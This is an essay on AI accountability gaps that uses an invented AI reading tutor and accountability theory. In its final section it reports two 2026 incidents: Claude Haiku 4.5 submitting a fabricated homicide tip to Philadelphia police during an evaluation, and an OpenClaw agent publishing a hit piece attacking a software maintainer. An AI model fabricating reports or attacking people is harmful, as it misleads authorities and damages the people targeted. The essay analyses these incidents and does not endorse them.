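# When an AI system works as intended and no one can answer for its effects

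## Background: a system that works and a harm that appears later

An accountability gap exists when people have been harmed and no person or institution is available to explain the conduct behind the harm, answer questions about it and face the consequences. Much of the writing on such gaps in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that fail or behave in ways their makers could not predict. But a gap can also arise when a system does what its makers wanted, if the harm takes long enough to appear. The following invented case shows how, and later sections return to it.

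In 2027, 400 schools adopt an AI reading tutor for their 200,000 pupils. The vendor built it to raise reading scores, and scores go up. Regulators examine the tutor and approve it. No one is careless at any point. The vendor is liquidated in 2034. By 2042, a child who was seven when the tutor arrived is twenty-two. That year, researchers find that the former pupils are markedly worse at studying unaided than other people their age. Assume that the tutor contributed to the difference. Who can these people ask to answer for it?

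The company is gone, but many of its former engineers are presumably alive, most of the schools are probably still open, and the state that approved the tutor very likely still has a regulator of some kind. Whether any of them owes the former pupils an answer depends on what kind of answer the pupils want, and everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish between several kinds.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

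Alignment means that an AI system acts as a specified party intends or values, and it always matters which party. The tutor was aligned with its vendor's intentions, since the vendor wanted higher reading scores and got them. In wider senses of the word, bad effects on the pupils would also count as misalignment. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system while it runs. The schools could have switched the tutor off on any morning in 2027, but they saw only rising scores and had no reason to.

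Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves praise or blame for an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives the usual two-part test. The person's act or omission must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only people who did not choose it and were not negligent in it. An executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake a subordinate would make if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The tutor's engineers meet the first condition but not the second, because the case stipulates that they did not know about the harm and were not careless in not knowing. Someone who thinks any competent maker of a teaching machine should expect pupils to rely on it is rejecting that stipulation, and would hold many people blameworthy.

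Liability is a legal duty to pay or make good, and it can exist without fault. A legislature could have made the vendor liable for any lasting harm to pupils, however careful it had been, but the former pupils would still have no company to sue in 2042 (legal time limits might stop them as well). Even when an insurer pays for a harm, it's possible that no one ever explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating liability and responsibility as the same thing, as people often do, because focusing narrowly on who must compensate leaves out much of what is valuable in responsibility.

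In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the contract terms for AI coding agents with the technical documentation for the same products. The terms make the user responsible for checking the output, but in the documentation they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether the user had done so. The contract therefore settles who bears the loss, but anyone who later investigates what happened has little evidence to use.

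Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The schools could have called the vendor in to explain a dip in scores in 2030, but nobody can call it in to explain anything in 2042.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be responsible for a harm before anyone can hold her accountable for it. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) describes a prominent view on which she must be. He contrasts it with the position of Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, who holds that responsibility is sufficient for accountability but not necessary. On her position, a person can owe an account of what her subordinate, pet or machine did. If the stricter view is right, no one has to answer to the former pupils, because no one was at fault. The case is interesting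 only if Nissenbaum's position, or something close to it, is right.

### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they owned. Now citizens expect the authorities to account to them. Mark Bovens tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which also gives the definition that most later work on AI borrows. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a way to establish whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable, and he thought the word had become too vague for that. He defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may suffer consequences.

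The actor can be an individual or an organisation. In the tutor case, the vendor is the obvious actor, but it need not be the only one. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that a society may designate an actor for reasons other than blame, such as having the money, being able to give the explanation, or holding a certain position in an organisation. The schools and the regulator might qualify on such grounds.

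The forum is whoever receives the account, which could be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior, or even a journalist. The former pupils could easily find one in 2042, since a parliamentary committee could take up their complaint within weeks.

Giving an account has to involve more than publishing information. A vendor that put all its test results on a public website in 2027 would have been transparent, and Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability. Transparency alone is not enough, because it doesn't require any particular body to examine what the vendor published and ask about it. The body passes judgment after questioning the vendor, and that judgment may be favourable.

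Consequences can be fines or criminal penalties, but Bovens avoids the word "sanctions". Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress, and an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to act. He does insist that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information.

Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Control, which Bovens understands as having power over someone's conduct, also includes orders, budgets and rules set in advance. The regulator exercised this kind of control when it approved the tutor in 2027. Bovens adds that accountability and control affect each other, because actors who expect to be questioned later adjust what they do now. So a company that does not expect to exist when the questions come seems to have less reason to adjust.

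An actor can also account fully to one forum and not at all to another. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which accounts quite well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect. He distinguishes an account owed under an agreement, as an employee owes one to an employer, from an account owed to whoever has suffered a wrong. The tutor's vendor could have reported to its customers every term on the measures the contract named, and those reports would not have covered how a pupil studies at twenty-two. Lechterman thinks accountability needs agreement on who owes what to whom, and a party able to deliver it. In 2042 both are in doubt, since the contract covered only reading scores and the company that signed it has gone.

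### From many hands to the responsibility gap

Three earlier pieces of work shaped the present debate. The first, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), was about government. Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a policy when so many contribute to it in so many ways. The usual responses were to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the organisation responsible as a whole, and Thompson objected that both distort the idea of responsibility. He wanted to judge each official by what that official had caused and willed, so the article that named the problem does not conclude that nobody is responsible. By 2017 Thompson saw a limit to this approach. Even after every individual has been given their full share of blame, the damage an organisation has done can exceed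 the sum of those individual faults, and some of the people who designed its procedures may no longer be around.

Bovens noticed the same turnover in committees. New members join, add their own rules, and often leave before it becomes obvious that the rules did not work. An organisation's actions are then frequently a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He lists four ways for a forum to proceed anyway, which are useful to apply to the tutor.

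A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor and avoid having to search for individuals. Courts like this method, but it no longer works against the vendor, which has been wound up. It remains open against the schools and the regulator. The forum can instead hold the person at the top to account, but the vendor's last chief executive led a company that no longer exists. It can also pick out any member and hold that person to account for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens considers this the most morally adequate method, but in the tutor case the many people it would judge did nothing wrong.

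Nissenbaum brought the subject to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She argued that computers were eroding accountability and named four barriers to it, which Cooper and colleagues restate and update for machine learning. One barrier is that software is the product of "many hands". A company with no single decision-maker writes it, several groups of engineers build separate parts, and those parts depend on hardware and other firms' programs. In machine learning, developers also often start from a model that another company has trained, which is itself the product of many hands.

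The second barrier is treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, whose developers can describe any misdiagnosis as one of the errors they had predicted. The third barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. People blame the machine, which makes as little sense as blaming the bullet in a shooting, and stop looking for whoever is behind it. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where a firm keeps the rights to its software but disclaims liability for the harm in its terms of service.

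Nissenbaum's barriers only partly fit the tutor case. One of them, the problem of many hands, does apply. But her essay drew on an account of blame that requires both causation and fault, and the barriers mostly describe how fault gets lost or hidden. Calling something a bug, for instance, disguises a faulty action as bad luck. The tutor had no bug, and there was no faulty action to disguise. Removing the barriers would help the former pupils learn who had done what, but they would find that those people had acted conscientiously.

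On first reading, the responsibility gap seems to be the idea closest to the tutor case. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that it is just to blame a person only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives in light of them. He thinks this explains why people ordinarily hold the operator responsible for what a machine does while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it has a flaw. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which lets the operator predict what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns his house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

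Even with ordinary machines, no one is held responsible for some losses. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and chooses its own route by comparison. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle was acting on experience it had gathered after landing. In Matthias's domestic example, a robot pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, then injures a small child.

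He argues that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, and that if it keeps learning while in use, no one can check beforehand everything it will do. This creates a growing class of cases, the responsibility gap, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

Matthias's gap comes from unpredictable behaviour, whereas the tutor behaved as expected and only its distant effects were unforeseen. The ordinary rule makes operators responsible for a machine that works to specification, which would include the schools, but the reason for the rule does not cover these effects. An operator accepts responsibility because she can learn from the manual what to expect, and the tutor's manual would have described lessons and reading scores. The schools could predict how the tutor would behave, but not how it would affect a pupil's habits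 fifteen years later. Matthias's condition for responsibility covers consequences as well as behaviour, so he would have grounds to excuse the schools. His diagnosis is still wrong for this case, and that matters in practice. A more predictable system, or a teacher checking every sentence the tutor produced, would do much to close the gap he describes but would not help the former pupils.

A recent thought experiment leaves the same case open. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines an automated car factory that runs once a person has pressed a button. If everything goes to plan, he finds it reasonable to hold that person responsible for the finished car. He begins to have doubts when the robots find a part missing and improvise. The tutor worked as planned, which suggests that someone should be responsible for its effects. But a finished car can be inspected at the end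 of the production run, whereas part of what the tutor produced was not visible until 2042. Calderonio also reports that some philosophers accept that Matthias's gap exists, others accept it but think it can be solved, and others deny it.

In the newest work, *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examine whether there is anyone to hold accountable at all. They start from Bovens's definition and Nissenbaum's barriers, but object that earlier authors mostly treated the barriers as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no actor exists who could fill the answering role, and none will until the arrangement itself changes. They derived 20 such conditions, including a slow erosion of accountability over time, from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. These sources are good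 evidence of what scholars and practitioners worry about, but weaker evidence of how often such arrangements occur. Nguyen and colleagues then detected 17 of the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer under a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The actor was missing from the start in that case, whereas the reading tutor's vendor was easy to find until 2034.

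## What puts someone in a position to answer

Suppose the former pupils find the tutor's lead designer in 2042. She has retired but remembers the project well and agrees to meet them. They might want to establish that certain decisions were hers, hear her reasons for them, or see her penalised. She may be the right person to answer some of these demands but not others.

### Attributing an act, asking for reasons and imposing a sanction

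Much of the philosophical work on these differences goes back to a dispute in the 1990s between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes. Wolf thought it superficial to call people responsible merely because an act expresses their values, since a traumatic childhood may have given them those values. Watson replied that attributing an act to someone on this basis is not superficial, because it shows what the person stands for. But he agreed that holding people accountable involves more. It means demanding certain conduct and responding adversely when people fall short, so it has to be fair to them. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for him to respect others, his cruelty may be truly his own, yet he may deserve less blame for it than someone who had it easier.

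David Shoemaker added another sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). In his terms, an answerable person is open to questions about the reasons she took to justify her act, while an accountable person is open to sanction, which can be as mild as expressed resentment. In his example, George gives his wife Martha carnations every year, which she dislikes, and misses her hints about what she would prefer. She is quietly disappointed in him. In another version, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that George is answerable for the flowers and accountable for the affairs.

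In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same title, Smith (2012) objects that this makes George's responsibility depend on Martha's mood. If she finally lost her temper and reproached him about the carnations, he and his conduct would be no different. Smith thinks that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that the fitting response depends on how serious the failure was, the critic's relationship to the person, and perhaps the critic's own record.

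The tutor case doesn't depend on who is right, because Smith also accepts that a person can be open to a question without deserving any particular penalty. This report uses "accountability" in Bovens's sense, which covers the whole exchange between actor and forum, whereas Shoemaker uses the word only for the sanction.

In 2042, some of these demands can easily be met without the others. Say the lead designer decided that the tutor should offer a hint whenever a pupil hesitated. The decision reflected her idea of good teaching, so it is hers, and the former pupils can ask her why she made it. But it would be unfair to penalise her, because she was not careless. If she had died in 2039, the decision would still be hers, but nobody could ask her about it. Parliament could also sanction the regulator for the 2027 approval by cutting its budget, even if every official involved had left and nobody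 on the present staff knew why they gave it.

The former pupils cannot assume that being responsible for a decision automatically makes the designer responsible for everything that followed from it. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extends responsibility from an act to its result when the agent meets a knowledge condition much like Thompson's. The designer does not meet that condition, through no fault of her own.

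People who cause harm unknowingly may still have to answer questions about what they did. *Answerability without Answers* (Hubbs, 2013) develops an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man pumps water into a house without knowing that someone has poisoned the water. It makes no sense to ask him why he is poisoning the household, since he doesn't know that he is, but we can ask why he is pumping and perhaps ask him to justify his ignorance. Likewise, the designer can reject the question "Why did you weaken our ability to study?" but not "Why did you have the system give hints so early?" or "Why did nobody test how we worked without it?" She would have to answer the last question even if a good answer would show that she was not to blame.

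In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between owing an explanation and being a fitting target of blame. They also defend a strict form of answerability that holds regardless of fault.

The tutor itself is poorly placed to do any of this. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, many philosophers separate excuses from exemptions. Someone who injures another person by pure accident has an excuse, but others can still expect consideration from them. Nobody can reasonably demand better behaviour from an exempt agent. The designer has an excuse, whereas the tutor is more like the puppy in one of Hubbs's examples, whose owner can scold it for ruining a couch but cannot sensibly ask it to justify itself. Some writers do speak of holding AI accountable. Lechterman reports that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders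 count modifying or deleting a system as a sanction on it. Nguyen and colleagues object that accountability is incomplete when its target cannot understand or internalise consequences. A stored copy of the tutor might generate a fluent explanation of its lessons, which investigators could treat as evidence, but deleting the copy afterwards would do nothing for the former pupils.

### Four gaps, and the ones the tutor opens

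Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who worry about "the" responsibility gap treat at least four problems as one. Matthias described only the culpability gap, in which nobody can legitimately blame any human for a harm. Their example is a road crash involving a driver, an automated driving system, a car maker, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. The crash was avoidable in principle, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it.

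A moral accountability gap opens when people become less able to explain to one another why they acted as they did. Such explanations often answer friendly questions, like why someone turned down a job. A doctor faces this gap when she relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The public accountability gap concerns officials' duty to explain themselves to a public forum. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

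An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not see that they ought to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her job.

By stipulation, no one in the tutor case was careless, so there is a culpability gap. That alone may not be very troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that starts from the fact that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept the same of AI if the risks are as low as is feasible and no one bears an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable.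 But after a bridge collapses, investigators can usually question the people who built and inspected it, and the former pupils complain that they may not even have anyone to question in this way.

The tutor case mainly concerns the two accountability gaps. By 2042 the designers may be unable to explain their choices, which would be a gap in moral accountability, and the regulator may be unable to explain its approval, which would be a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps to complicated organisations, learning systems, opaque algorithms, the handing of public work to private firms, and professionals who do not know or cannot meet their obligations. They do not list the passage of time, which is the cause here. Even if the tutor had been fully transparent in 2027 and every official could have explained every decision, the gaps could still have opened as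 people left and files disappeared.

There may also have been an active responsibility gap in 2027, if nobody had the task of checking how the pupils were doing ten or fifteen years later. This is compatible with the stipulation that no one was negligent, because everyone could have done their job properly if no one's job included that check.

### Five conditions for answering

Someone can be answerable, in Smith's sense, without being in a position to answer. She says a responsible person is open to demands for justification "in principle", even if nobody is in a position to make the demand. She also thinks people can be answerable for reasons they don't remember. This suits a theory of what makes an act someone's own, but the former pupils need a party who can reply.

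What such a party needs follows from the relation itself. *Holding others responsible*, a paper on the people to whom others are responsible, quotes Watson's remark that responsibility has three terms: someone is responsible to others for something. Bovens's definition adds that the party must explain itself to a forum and may face consequences. People who have suffered a harm usually want something put right as well. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, which asks when somebody should step in for a missing responsible party, lists apportioning blame, compensation and apology as widely accepted functions of a theory of responsibility. Together these give five conditions:

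- The party still exists.
- It had a part in the outcome.
- It can find out what people did and why.
- It has the authority to explain and to repair.
- A forum can reach it.

One way to test the list is to remove each condition while keeping the others and see whether the former pupils lose anything that matters.

The vendor's existence cannot quite be removed on its own, because no forum can reach a company that has ceased to exist. The closest test is a case where the vendor is gone but a complete archive, money in a trust, and a court ready to hear the case remain. The former pupils could then read why the vendor chose early hints, and they could receive compensation. They could not ask the vendor a follow-up question or hear it admit that it should have tested something else. That is a real loss, but a smaller one than if the archive were gone too.

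A university institute might hold the whole archive, have public money to run study courses for the former pupils, and report to parliament. If it had no part in the tutor, it could explain what happened better than anyone else, but only as an expert witness, with no conduct of its own to defend. This example doesn't settle how large a part someone must have played to be answerable. Far more aircraft bombed Dresden in the Second World War than were needed to destroy the city, so any one pilot could say that his bombs made no difference. The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks the pilots were accountable anyway, because they intentionally took part. Similarly, a school that supplied some 500 of the 200,000 pupils could hardly avoid questions by pointing out that the tutor would have gone ahead without it.

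Having had a part in developing a system is not enough to put someone in a position to answer for its effects either. Longo's (2026) report on drone swarms for disaster response, *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, lists the replies that people in a chain of development can give. Designers can say that they built only an early framework, data scientists that they only chose the metrics, quality assurers that they found the system met its requirements, and managers that they relied on experts. All of these replies could be true in the tutor case.

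The loss of information is harder to judge. Suppose the regulator still exists, has all its powers and appears before parliament, but someone destroyed the 2027 file long ago and nobody remembers the reasons for the approval. On Shoemaker's view, it is pointless to demand reasons from someone who cannot give any. He mentions a mother who goes on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Hubbs replies that people can be answerable without having an answer. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" accepts that the question applies to him, and he can admit that he has no defence. Likewise, the mother can admit that her care is unjustified.

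By the same reasoning, the regulator could admit that it cannot defend its approval. The former pupils might value that admission, but it wouldn't tell them what the regulator knew in 2027, and a regulator that has forgotten its reasons cannot tell whether they were good. The condition therefore seems necessary for a full answer but not for a bare admission.

*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a system for investigating harms that involve several AI agents. The system would work out what caused a harm from records of what the agents did and what authority people gave them. Its stated targets are the culpability and public accountability gaps, and closing either one requires evidence of what happened. Such records would let the regulator meet the condition of being able to find out what happened, but they would not keep a vendor in business or make anyone appear before parliament.

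The lead designer had a part, remembers it, and will come if a committee invites her. She has full authority to explain her own choices, but none to speak for the company, release its money or offer the former pupils a remedy. She is therefore in a position to answer if that means only explaining one's own share, but not if it includes repair. Bovens requires only that the actor may face consequences, and a committee could publicly criticise her, so the demand for repair goes beyond his definition.

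Finally, imagine that the vendor survived but moved abroad in 2034, with its archive and its money, to a country whose courts will not hear the case. It could still answer, but nobody could force it to. A forum also needs standing to ask. Philosophers have argued that hypocrites lose the standing to blame others, so a parliament that paid for the tutor might lack the standing to blame its makers. But as Hubbs notes, asking someone why they did something is not yet blaming them, so a forum that has lost the standing to blame may still be entitled to question. Whether the people harmed have standing to question if they were born after the decision is a separate problem.

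Different parties may meet different conditions. In 2042 the designer knows the reasons, the schools still exist, and the state has money. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), a paper about interpretations produced with generative AI, allows that several parties may share responsibility for a judgment, provided the arrangement stays identifiable and people can still use it to explain, question, revise or withdraw the judgment. A designer, 400 schools and a finance ministry that have never dealt with one another do not obviously amount to such an arrangement, although it might be possible to organize them into one.

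### The argument

It is now possible to state the argument for an accountability gap in full.

1. The system did what its designers intended, and no one was negligent.
2. It contributed to serious harm to people who have a claim to an answer.
3. To be in a position to answer for that harm, a party must meet the five conditions.
4. When the harm shows, no party meets them.
5. So no one is in a position to answer, although alignment succeeded.

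"Alignment" in the conclusion means alignment with the designers' intentions. The argument is valid, and steps 3 and 4 are enough to show that no one can answer. Step 2 shows why that matters, since hardly anyone sees a gap when no one can answer for a hurricane. Step 1 rules out the familiar explanation that the system failed or somebody was careless. Step 1 does not help show that no one can answer, because a negligent vendor that had gone into liquidation would be just as hard to question.

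Someone who denies step 1 could say that the vendor should have foreseen the harm, or that a tutor which harms its pupils was never aligned in any meaningful sense. To show negligence, the critic needs a standard of care that the vendor failed to meet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that standards for AI are as settled as those for bridges, which makes it hard to prove carelessness and equally hard to rule it out. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes the philosopher Peter Königs's view that genuine gaps are rare, because most of the harms in supposed examples come from malice or ignorance.

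A critic can reject step 2 by rejecting any one of its claims. The tutor may not have contributed to the difference, given everything else that happened to these people between 2027 and 2042. Being worse at studying unaided may not be a serious harm if they also read better. Or the harm may be serious without giving anyone a claim to an answer, which is roughly how Simpson and Müller would treat a risk that society had kept low and shared fairly. A critic who makes this last objection has to explain why the former pupils are more like victims of a storm than victims of a decision.

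Denying step 3 means showing that someone could be in a position to answer without meeting all five conditions. Hubbs's example of the petty thief suggests that the condition about finding out could be dropped. Anyone who thinks the designer's testimony is enough would drop the condition about repair. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* discusses David Enoch's more radical idea that a person who was not responsible can take responsibility afterwards. But even Enoch restricts this to matters at the edge of the person's own agency, so his idea would weaken the condition of having had a part, not remove it. The argument requires only that the five conditions be necessary, so any condition missing from the list would make answering even harder.

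Step 4 is a factual claim about each case, and it is false if even one surviving party meets the conditions. The tutor case as told so far does not establish it. The regulator probably still exists, it approved the tutor, and parliament can summon it. Step 4 would be true only if the regulator had lost its records or its powers, the schools could neither explain the design nor repair the harm, and no successor had taken over the vendor's duties. Even then, a critic could say that the designer, the schools and the state can answer together.

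## How accountability differs from alignment and control

The first step of the argument is that the tutor did what its designers intended and that no one was negligent. The absence of negligence is a stipulation, so a reader who rejects it is discussing a different case. Alignment is harder to settle by stipulation. Some people will doubt that a system can be aligned if it leaves its users worse at studying. Others may think that once a system does what its makers want, there is little left for anyone to answer for. Both groups assume that alignment and answerability go together.

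### Four combinations

The table sorts cases by whether the system acted as the people who built or ran it intended, and by whether, when the problem is discovered, anyone meets the five conditions for being in a position to answer.

| | Someone can answer | No one can answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned with its makers' or operator's intentions** | The reading tutor, if researchers had found the harm in 2030 | The reading tutor in 2042, if step 4 is true |
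| **Not aligned with them** | Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | The OpenClaw agent's attack on a software maintainer |

In the upper left cell, researchers notice the weak study habits in 2030. The vendor is still in business and has its files, and the schools can call it in. The software, pupils and effect are the same as in the upper right cell. Only the date of discovery differs, so the tutor's alignment cannot determine whether anyone can answer for it. The tutor is invented, but a possible case is enough to refute the claim that alignment guarantees that someone can answer for a system. The lower cells draw on events from 2026.

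In July of that year Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide, with a tip form for the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text the model submitted. In it, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

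The tip was misaligned with what Anthropic wanted, although it may not have broken any of Anthropic's written rules. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted as one of four kinds of unintended action. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

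Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although Anthropic's own note gives the date as 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They searched the site's records and found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic published an explanation, said it was changing its training, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

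The case meets most of Bovens's requirements. An actor explained what had happened, a forum passed judgment on it, and the actor faced public criticism. But the exchange began because Anthropic chose to disclose the tip. The model had left the name and contact fields empty and the message was in a spam folder, so the police would have had trouble finding the company. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent verification. The case shows that someone can answer for a misaligned system, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have compelled Anthropic to do so.

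The OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer used the name MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 it offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Nobody had yet claimed the agent when Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that law, journalism and hiring all rest on the assumption that people can trace every action to an individual.

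Six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, the operator said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, had supervised it with replies of five to ten words, and had not read the post before it went up. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company had a full picture of what the agent was doing.

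This still isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because Shambaugh could not verify the story and nobody could impose consequences on a person they couldn't identify. On his blog, The Shamblog, he contrasted this with the case of the news site Ars Technica, whose coverage of the attack included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error, its reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with.

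No one is certain that the agent was misaligned, either. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that it wrote the attack without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. If the operator ordered it, the agent did what its operator intended and belongs in the upper row, though with plenty of fault involved. It would stay in the right-hand column whether or not it was aligned, because Shambaugh would still have nobody he could identify and hold to account.

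The same two incidents also show that control differs from accountability. The OpenClaw operator could presumably have shut the agent down at any time, but left it running for six days after the attack. Anthropic did not learn of the false tip for more than ten weeks, far too late to stop or correct it, yet Anthropic was the one that answered.

### Tracking and tracing

Perhaps control should mean more than the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, since an off switch is of limited use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that some writers already use "the AI control problem" for the whole task of making a system's actions desirable. The notion of control most relevant to accountability comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den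 Hoven. Campaigners and governments had been demanding meaningful human control over autonomous weapons without an agreed account of what it was, and the paper tried to supply one.

"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people have the kind of control over an action that responsibility requires if the action comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. The paper derives two conditions from this, tracking and tracing.

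Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a commander has a reason not to strike a building because civilians have just entered it, a weapon that meets this condition holds its fire, whether or not anyone is steering it. A soldier who presses a button every time a prompt appears on his screen may lack meaningful control, even though he fires the weapon.

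Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human involved in the system's design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly direct moral reactions, such as blame, at them because of those effects. In the familiar case of drunk driving, the driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but we trace the crash back to when he was sober and decided to drink, knowing that he would drive home.

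The Philadelphia incident meets the tracing condition fairly well, because people at Anthropic set up the test, could have known that the model was able to fill in forms, and accepted that they had to explain the incident. It fails the tracking condition, because the model did something they had good reason not to want.

The reading tutor can be the opposite case. It supplies harder texts if a teacher thinks a pupil needs them, and it shortens the lesson if a pupil tires after ten minutes. Tracking holds because the tutor responds to the adults' reasons and to the relevant facts. But suppose the engineers know how the tutor chooses its hints and have never watched children do their homework. The teachers know the children but not how the tutor chooses hints, and the official who approved it has read only a summary. Tracing fails because nobody understands both what the system does and what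 it may do to a child's habits.

The tutor still met the tracking condition, although a critic could object that it did not respond to the reason teachers have always had to want pupils who can work alone. The objection would hold if pupils had visibly given up whenever someone took the tablet away, because a system that tracked the teachers' reasons would then have changed its behaviour. But in the case as described, nobody in 2027 could detect that the pupils' habits were weakening, so a system that responded to every reason the teachers had, and to every fact then available, would have taught in the same way. No system could meet a tracking condition that required it to respond to facts nobody could detect.

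Suppose instead that the tracing condition had been met. The lead designer understood the tutor and its possible effects on study habits, reasonably judged the risk small, and accepted that people might one day blame her. If she dies in 2039, investigators in 2042 can still trace the outcome to her, but the former pupils cannot ask her anything. Her understanding at the time is enough for tracing, but only a party that exists now can answer to them. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control throughout its working life and leave nobody able to answer for it later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered their conditions partly as a guide for designers, but no design can ensure that a system's designer will still be alive in fifteen years.

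### If the effects were bad, was the tutor ever aligned?

The most convincing form of the objection to step 1 starts from what the vendor wanted. Its staff wanted children to become good learners and took high reading scores as a sign that this was happening. If asked in 2027 whether they would be content with adults who read well but could not study unaided, they would have said no at once. So the tutor did not do what they really wanted. On this view, the vendor had not finished solving the alignment problem, and successful alignment would leave no separate accountability problem. Money spent on archives and tribunals would then do more good if it went into systems that serve what people really want.

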